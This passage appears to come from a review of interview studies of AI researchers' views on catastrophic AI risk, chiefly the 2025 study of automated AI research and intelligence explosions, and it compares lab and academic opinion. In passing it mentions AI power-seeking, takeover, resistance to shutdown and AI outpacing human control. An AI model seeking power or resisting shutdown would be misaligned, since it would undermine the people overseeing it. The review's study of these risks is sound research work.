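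Nine of the 17 interviewees thought the field had relied too much on theoretical arguments, especially those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Turner complained about long chains of reasoning that nobody tried to test. Jamie Bernardi thought that if an AI seeks power, it may have learned to do so from human behaviour in its training data rather than by working out that power is useful. Evan Hubinger defended the earlier theoretical work, saying there had been no highly capable general models to experiment on, but agreed that the best work was now empirical.

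Researchers who rated readings for Gates and Burns had made much the same complaint. Based on his survey of 111 people, Field had suggested that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Unfamiliarity can't explain the complaint from McLean's interviewees, who knew the research well and all took existential risk at least somewhat seriously.

They also disagreed about how to present the risk. Four thought some people in the field put others off with extreme or strange views. David Krueger thought safety researchers were too afraid of sensational language such as "AI might take over", which gets attention and makes the concern clear. Hobbhahn had given nearly the opposite advice, and neither had tested his advice.

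McLean chose people partly for their seniority and variety of opinion, and partly because he could reach them. He could not get an interview with anyone from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential and unusually pessimistic organisation that several interviewees criticised. His interviews show that specialists disagree about which catastrophe is most likely, but not how many hold each view.

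### Interviews about AI that does AI research

Krueger, Hubinger and Cotra all told McLean that a critical threshold would come when AI systems could do AI research. Krueger later co-wrote *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), a study of this possibility based on interviews with 25 of 182 invited researchers in August and September 2025. Seven interviewees worked at frontier laboratories, which the study defined as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and four had left one. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

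Earlier interviews covered the same technology but did not focus on its dangers. Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* reports eight researchers' views on which tasks AI would take over and when. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* draws on interviews with five researchers, mostly about bottlenecks.

Seventeen of the 25 people in the 2025 study described a similar path in which AI first speeds up programmers, then handles parts of a research project under human direction, and finally runs whole research cycles by itself. By that stage people would be slowing the work down, and one professor expected companies to try to remove them. If each system could design a better successor faster than the last one did, progress would accelerate. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and its extreme form an intelligence explosion.

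Only two people clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but 16 expressed technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven discussed limits on computing power, which some saw as an engineering problem and others as a possible physical barrier. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and coming up with ideas, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI.

A PhD student argued that language models could not produce ideas that transform a field, partly because nobody can recognise such ideas in advance. AI has since solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, which greatly weakens the doubt about its ability to do original work. The point about recognising good ideas holds up better, because a computer can check a finished proof but people may need years to find out whether a new research direction was worth following.

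### Why most of them were worried

Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. Sixteen expressed doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 did both. As in the 2022 interviews, many people took a danger seriously while doubting part of the case for it. The two views are consistent, because AI research might accelerate enough to cause serious trouble without growing explosively.

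The most common reason, given in 18 transcripts, was that automated research would amplify every other risk. Faster progress could bring better tools for cyberattacks or biological weapons and leave less time to prepare for them. This reason requires believing in at least one other serious danger from AI, but that danger does not have to be misalignment. People with different worries can therefore accept it more easily than either of Gates's arguments.

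The interviewer may have encouraged this answer, though, because the script included a question about whether people saw ways automated AI research would significantly amplify other risks. Some of the 18 would surely have raised the point without that prompt, but it's unclear how many.

In 17 transcripts, interviewees feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Regulators would be writing rules for systems that companies had already replaced. This problem would be worse if companies kept their best systems to themselves. Of the 20 people who clearly addressed whether companies would do this, ten expected them to, four expected public release and six gave mixed answers. Those who expected secrecy pointed to competition and to limited computing power, which a company could use for its own research instead of serving customers. Others said that laboratories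 need revenue and have to show investors that it is growing.

Concentration of power came up in six transcripts. The concern was that the first company or country to automate AI research might use its lead to advance so fast that nobody could catch up. Field and colleagues' abstract describes this as one of the most frequently raised concerns, but it came up much less often than the other two. The fear that people would lose their jobs or their relevance was just as common as the concern about power.

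These worries are all about speed and who benefits from it. A company could build a perfectly obedient AI researcher and still outpace regulators or gain too much power. The interviews are therefore poor evidence about whether frontier researchers accept the two arguments Gates presented, even though most of those interviewed were clearly concerned about AI.

Interviewees who agreed about the risk still disagreed about what to do. They were divided over red lines, thresholds that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. One difficulty was that a precise threshold, such as a test score, is easy to enforce but may have little to do with the danger. Several who doubted that red lines would work preferred to require companies to report their progress.

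### The divide between laboratories and universities

Researchers at frontier laboratories mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvement. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. Each group had an explanation for the other's view.

Lab researchers stressed what they had seen firsthand. One former employee said people inside the labs remember what systems could do two and four years earlier, and which objections proved false. All the current lab employees reported regular discussions of recursive improvement, and one was impressed that company leaders brought up the dangers themselves. Another said academics could not discuss such things without fear of losing funding.

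Some academics agreed that their environment discouraged discussion of the subject. A PhD student said that anyone who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor said that scepticism is part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise seem to know too little. Academics also have good reasons to be sceptical. AI researchers have made grand promises for decades and often failed to keep them, and reviewers are supposed to look for weaknesses.

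More sceptical interviewees pointed out that laboratories answer to investors and so have a motive to exaggerate. People who strongly believe in the technology are also more likely to leave a university for a laboratory. Field heard three explanations: first-hand experience, hype and this selection effect.

The interviews can't show how much each explanation contributes to the divide. If first-hand experience accounts for most of it, academics should give laboratory researchers' forecasts more weight, because those researchers have seen evidence that others have not. But the forecasts mainly reflect who chose to work at the laboratories if selection is the larger cause. Commercial motives explain optimistic public statements better than they explain what employees say in anonymous interviews, although people can come to believe their employer's claims.

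Rapid progress since 2025 supports the laboratory researchers' view of near-term capabilities. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the leading laboratories' code and doing a growing share of their research. The early stages of the path now look much more likely than many academics thought, but it is still unclear whether the improvements will compound into an intelligence explosion.

The divide between academics and laboratory researchers was also incomplete. The professor who described academia's culture of scepticism saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work. A laboratory researcher objected to the "all or nothing view" of self-improvement and expected gradual change. Most of those who had minimal concern were academics, but 20 of the 25 interviewees named the risk among the most serious. That leaves at most five with minimal concern, so at least four of the nine academics must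 have been among the 20.

Neither Gates's interviews nor the 2023 survey of conference authors showed much difference between academia and industry, possibly because "industry" in those studies included many people at start-ups and ordinary technology companies. In the 2025 interviews, the three people from industry outside the frontier laboratories also tended to expect major obstacles. The divide may instead be between the frontier laboratories and everyone else, but three people are far too few to establish that.

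Views may also vary by region. Participants who knew Chinese research communities reported widespread scepticism about an intelligence explosion, and a professor from China said companies there were more interested in making money from applications. Several people with European perspectives described similar doubts. Field and colleagues call these comparisons speculative because they had little data from outside the United States.

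By August 2026, according to Field, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a public statement that their companies could be close to automating AI research. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that work. Signing a public statement takes more commitment than answering an interviewer's question, but OpenAI and Anthropic employees took little professional risk by signing because their companies had formally endorsed the statement.

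### Comparing 2025 with 2022

The 2022 and 2025 studies differ too much to conclude from them that researchers have become more worried. In 2022, 58% of the researchers accepted the alignment problem argument, and in 2025, 20 of 25 were worried.

| | 2022 interviews | 2025 interviews |
|---|---|---|
| People interviewed | 97 | 25 |
| Main way of finding them | Random emails to conference authors | Relevant papers and workshops, and personal networks |
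| Subject of the invitation or introduction | AI and the future of the field | AI that accelerates AI research |
| Main risk discussed | Wrong objectives and resistance to shutdown | Automation of AI research |
| Interviewer's approach | Presented arguments and debated them | Asked for views and reasons |
| Who sorted the answers | Mostly one person | One person, with Claude for the charts |

Field and colleagues found seven of their 25 interviewees through papers on AI-assisted research or intelligence explosions, eight through conference workshops, including one on self-improving models, and ten through recommendations and professional connections. Some of those connections came from ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, a training programme for safety researchers that also funded the study. The team looked for contrary views, but a typical conference author had little chance of being interviewed.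 Eleven interviewees worked or had worked at frontier laboratories, whereas Gates had interviewed only a few people from OpenAI and DeepMind.

The coding is another source of uncertainty. Field developed the themes alone, so nobody measured how often a second reader would have agreed. For the charts, including the one on how seriously people took the risk, Claude read each anonymised transcript separately and assigned the person to a category. An AI system usefully applies the same instructions to every transcript, but it can also repeat the same mistake. At least one published figure is hard to reconcile with the others. In the abstract, 17 of 25 people expected companies to increasingly reserve advanced systems for internal use, but in the results only ten expected this outright and six gave mixed answers.

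Unlike Gates, Field did not try to persuade anyone. The 2025 interviewees heard definitions of an intelligence explosion, and those who had not read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent, heard a summary of it. They still mostly described opinions they already held. Some may have worried about AI for years, and others may have changed their minds after ChatGPT, but nobody had recorded their earlier views for comparison.

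Someone could measure a change by interviewing the 2022 participants again with Gates's questions, since most of their transcripts are public and record what they thought before ChatGPT.
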